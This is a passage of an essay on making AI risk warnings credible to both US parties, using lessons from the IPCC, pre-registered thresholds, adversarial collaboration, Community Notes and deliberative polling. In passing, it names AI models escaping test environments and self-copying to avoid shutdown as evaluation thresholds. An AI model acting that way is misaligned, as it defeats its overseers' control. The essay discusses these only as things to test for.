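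Line-by-line approval makes it harder for a government to disown the findings later. It also lets governments remove things they dislike. In 2014, delegates cut figures showing emissions by groups of countries from one summary, because the grouping might have affected treaty negotiations. The process is slow, with five to eight years between full assessments.

For the *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, governments nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report decide what it says. They have published it yearly, with shorter updates in between. Their independence makes the process much faster and prevents a single government from blocking a sentence, but politicians haven't committed themselves to the wording and can more easily ignore it. The United Nations has created an AI panel modelled more closely on the IPCC.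 In 2025, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* described American opposition as a serious obstacle to such international efforts.

Government approval did not stop Americans from dividing over climate change. In February 2007, George W. Bush's Republican administration joined other governments in approving an IPCC summary that said humans had very likely caused most recent warming. Yet a year later, Republicans were less likely to believe this than they had been in 2001. Most voters did not know the officials who negotiated the wording in Paris, and heard about climate change from politicians and commentators. Many Republicans also remained unpersuaded after learning that scientists agreed.

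The IPCC's errors received more attention than its thousands of correct statements. Its 2007 assessment wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and critics used this to attack the rest of the report. A panel on AI will probably make more mistakes because the evidence changes faster.

Members of Congress could do more than foreign delegates to communicate a panel's findings to voters. In November 2026, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety. They plan to have developers, independent experts and officials brief lawmakers after AI incidents, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). If Republican and Democratic members hear the same evidence from the same people before their leaders take sides, they may be less likely to give voters opposite accounts of it.

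### Deciding in advance what counts as dangerous

When a company tests a model and then announces that the result isn't worrying, outsiders can't tell whether it would have said the same about any result. The company can reassure them by publishing a threshold before the test. For example, it could commit to treating the model as dangerous if it escapes a specified test environment in more than one of 100 attempts, and state what it will do if that happens. Critics could then dispute the threshold before either side knew the result.

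Medical researchers have tried something similar by registering a trial's main outcome in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers had more freedom to choose which outcome to emphasise, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when registration was required, only two of 25 did. Other things changed too, but fixing the outcome in advance seems to have made it harder to find success in the data afterwards.

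AI companies already publish thresholds in their safety policies, but they can rewrite them. OpenAI said in its April 2025 policy that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A threshold would be more credible if an outside body kept it and any change took effect only after the next test. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) suggests a related arrangement, in which developers would set out the case that a system is safe before releasing it. If anything later weakened a claim in that case, developers would have to report it to the government as an incident within 24 hours.

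A vague threshold lets people argue about whether it has been crossed. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, but their statement did not specify the lines. A precise threshold can still be set at the wrong level. Officials said the break-in at Hugging Face was not serious enough to require a report under California's law. People who hear that a famous incident fell below the threshold may conclude that the law is useless or that the incident was trivial.

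Sceptics and believers could go further and design a test together. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration. Each side states what it expects, both agree on a method and on which results would count against them, and a neutral person often settles disputes. For example, Daniel Kahneman found that happiness stopped rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. In 2023, with Barbara Mellers mediating, they reanalysed the data and agreed that happiness levelled off mainly among the least happy fifth of people.

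This hasn't worked as well when the disagreement is larger. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither figure had moved much. But the two groups identified questions whose answers would change their minds somewhat, such as whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A joint test could address such a question, and has a better chance of producing agreement than a debate about extinction.

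People can also break a promise to accept a result. In 2011, the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the quality of temperature records, led a new analysis of them, partly funded by a foundation run by Charles Koch, an industrialist who opposed climate regulation. The climate sceptic Anthony Watts said he would accept the result even if it proved him wrong. The analysis confirmed the warming, and Watts rejected it, objecting to the method. Signing an agreement on the method beforehand would have made it harder for him to do so, but such an agreement can't bind the millions of people who follow the argument without taking part.

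### How Community Notes finds agreement

A warning can also lose people because of how someone explains it. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, tries to find explanations that people with different views accept. Users write short notes correcting or adding context to posts, and others rate them. The software publishes a note only if it gets support from people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula it uses to explain each rating:

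rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The average is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and leniency is how much more generous than average a particular rater is. The software infers viewpoints from past ratings by finding which people tend to like the same notes, without any labels for who is liberal or conservative. It then finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, and uses the note's helpfulness to decide whether to publish it.

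Suppose 20 people rate each of two notes about an AI incident, with 1 meaning helpful and 0 meaning unhelpful. People on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and people on the right have +1. The average is 0.3, and everyone's leniency is 0. (These figures are invented, and the real software shrinks large values somewhat.)

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful votes from the left | 9 of 10 | 18 of 18 |
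| Helpful votes from the right | 9 of 10 | 0 of 2 |
| All helpful votes | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0 | −0.5 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Outcome | Published | Hidden |

Both sides give note A an average rating of 0.9, so viewpoint explains none of the difference between 0.3 and 0.9, and the note's helpfulness must be 0.6. For note B, the left's rating is 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1, and the right's is 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. If the software gave note B a helpfulness of 0.6, it would wrongly predict that people on the right liked it too. The helpfulness cut-off for publication is 0.4, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), so only note A appears. Both notes would have qualified under an earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful.

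*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that anyone can check the system's decisions, because X publishes the code and the data. That is unusually open for a social media company. In survey experiments, Wojcik and colleagues found that the notes the system selected improved people's understanding of misleading posts. When Twitter, as X was then called, used the system on its site, people who saw the selected notes were less likely to share the posts. The researchers worked for Twitter, but the experiments assigned people at random.

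The main weakness is that the software measures agreement rather than accuracy, so it would hide Note B even if the note were entirely accurate. Once a subject has become a mark of party loyalty, one side may reject the notes that matter most. Organised groups can also try to fake agreement. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) mentions some of X's defences, which include looking for groups of accounts that rate together.

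Community Notes also places everyone on a single scale, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains. That could be a problem for notes about AI, because Republican populists disagree with the industry's Republican allies. A note that pleased Democrats and populists might seem to have support from both left and right even though many other Republicans would reject it. Raters can judge whether a note is clear and well sourced, but they have no more access to a company's records than anyone else. Community Notes could help people agree on how to describe an incident after someone trustworthy has established what happened.

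### A weekend with the other side

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed deliberative polling to find out what people would think if they had time to study an issue. Researchers survey a random sample about the issue, invite the same people to discuss it, and survey them again. Participants read material that advisers from different sides have checked, talk in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another.

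For *America in One Room* in September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, foreign policy and the environment. Another group answered the same surveys without attending. Participants moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided the parties most. For example, Republican support for making illegal immigrants leave the country before they could apply to stay fell from about 80% to about 40%, and Democrats became less keen on some of their party's costly proposals. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party afterwards.

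These changes are far larger than any the consensus messages about climate change produced. But participants, unlike the voters who stayed at home, spent days on the subject, away from their usual news and friends, and knew that researchers were watching. A deliberative poll on AI warnings could show what informed Americans of both parties would accept, but someone would still have to persuade everyone else to care.

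Ireland offers one example of how a channel can earn trust across party lines. In 2016, it set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chosen at random to resemble the population, which spent several weekends discussing the country's abortion ban. The assembly recommended changing the law, and 66% of voters agreed to lift the ban in a 2018 referendum. Opinion had been shifting for years, so the assembly may not have changed the result. But it gave politicians a recommendation from ordinary people, which was safer to follow than one from an opposing party.

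### What candour costs

An institution can also be more open about doubts and bad news. Officials and companies often fear that admitting these will make people lose confidence, but the reversal on masks suggests that a lack of candour can damage confidence too.

Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of being open about a COVID-19 vaccine's drawbacks. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, more than 13,000 people took part, half Danes and half Americans. Some read a clear account of the drawbacks, and others read vague reassurance. The clear account made people less willing to be vaccinated but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it reduced trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

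The effect of an honest message depends on what it says. In a British trial in April 2021, 2,928 adults read one of three messages about the COVID-19 vaccines, according to The Communication Initiative. One, adapted from the National Health Service's website, encouraged vaccination. Readers found messages that set out the evidence and its uncertainties at least as trustworthy. People with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found them slightly more trustworthy, as the Harvard School of Public Health notes, and a warning about AI most needs to reach people who are similarly unconvinced.

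Speakers seem to lose little trust by admitting uncertainty if they state it precisely. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. They showed some people a figure on its own, such as one for unemployment, and others the same figure with a range or a verbal caution that it might be higher or lower. The range reduced trust in the figure only slightly and hardly affected trust in the source. The verbal caution reduced trust more, possibly because readers couldn't tell how wrong the figure might be.

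A range can also protect the speaker if things turn out badly. In December 2020, Stedtnitz et al. told 2,165 people about an imaginary vaccine and gave some of them a range for its safety and effectiveness. The range didn't make people less willing to take the vaccine. The researchers then revealed that the results were worse than expected but within the range, and people who had seen the range lost less confidence than those who hadn't.

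The details of the Hugging Face break-in came out over several weeks, and giving a range for the damage would have helped during that time. A company looks evasive if it first announces that three systems were affected and later admits to seven. If it had said that it knew of three and that there could be as many as ten, seven would have fit its account. The range has to reflect what the company believes, though. Readers will learn to ignore a company that always says the damage could be anything from trivial to enormous, because that estimate can never be wrong.

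A survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines suggests that unclear and incomplete communication can make people more sceptical. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand and 61% felt that key information was missing. People don't always know why they hold an opinion, but these complaints are consistent with the experiments.

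None of these experiments included a hostile politician, and only Petersen's had a large American sample. Candour is still the easiest of these changes, because a company or an agency can adopt it without a new law or anyone else's permission.

### Which design helps at which step

The table matches each design to the step of a warning it mainly strengthens. The ratings describe how well the evidence, usually from fields other than AI, shows that each design does its job. They would be lower if they measured whether the designs bring Republicans and Democrats together on AI.

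| Design | Step it mainly strengthens | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation | Belief and action | Moderate: decades of aviation experience and bipartisan votes in Congress, but no experiment |
| Confidential reporting | Detection and disclosure | Moderate: heavy use by pilots for 50 years, with an uncertain effect on accidents |
| Whistleblower protection | Disclosure | Moderate: employees expose more fraud where the law rewards them |
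| Auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays directly | Detection and belief | Strong on honesty, from a randomised experiment on pollution; untested on public trust |
| Government AI institutes | Detection | Weak: they have found faults, but trust in them may change with the president |
| Expert panels | Relay | Weak: the IPCC informed governments but did not prevent a partisan gap |
| Thresholds published before a test | Belief and action | Moderate on honesty, from medical trials; untested on public trust |
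| Joint tests by sceptics and believers | Belief | Weak: a few cases, with mixed results |
| Community Notes | Relay | Moderate: experiments by the company's own researchers |
| Deliberative polling | Belief | Strong for the people who take part, weak for everyone else |
| Candour about bad news and uncertainty | Belief | Strong: several randomised experiments, mostly on vaccines |
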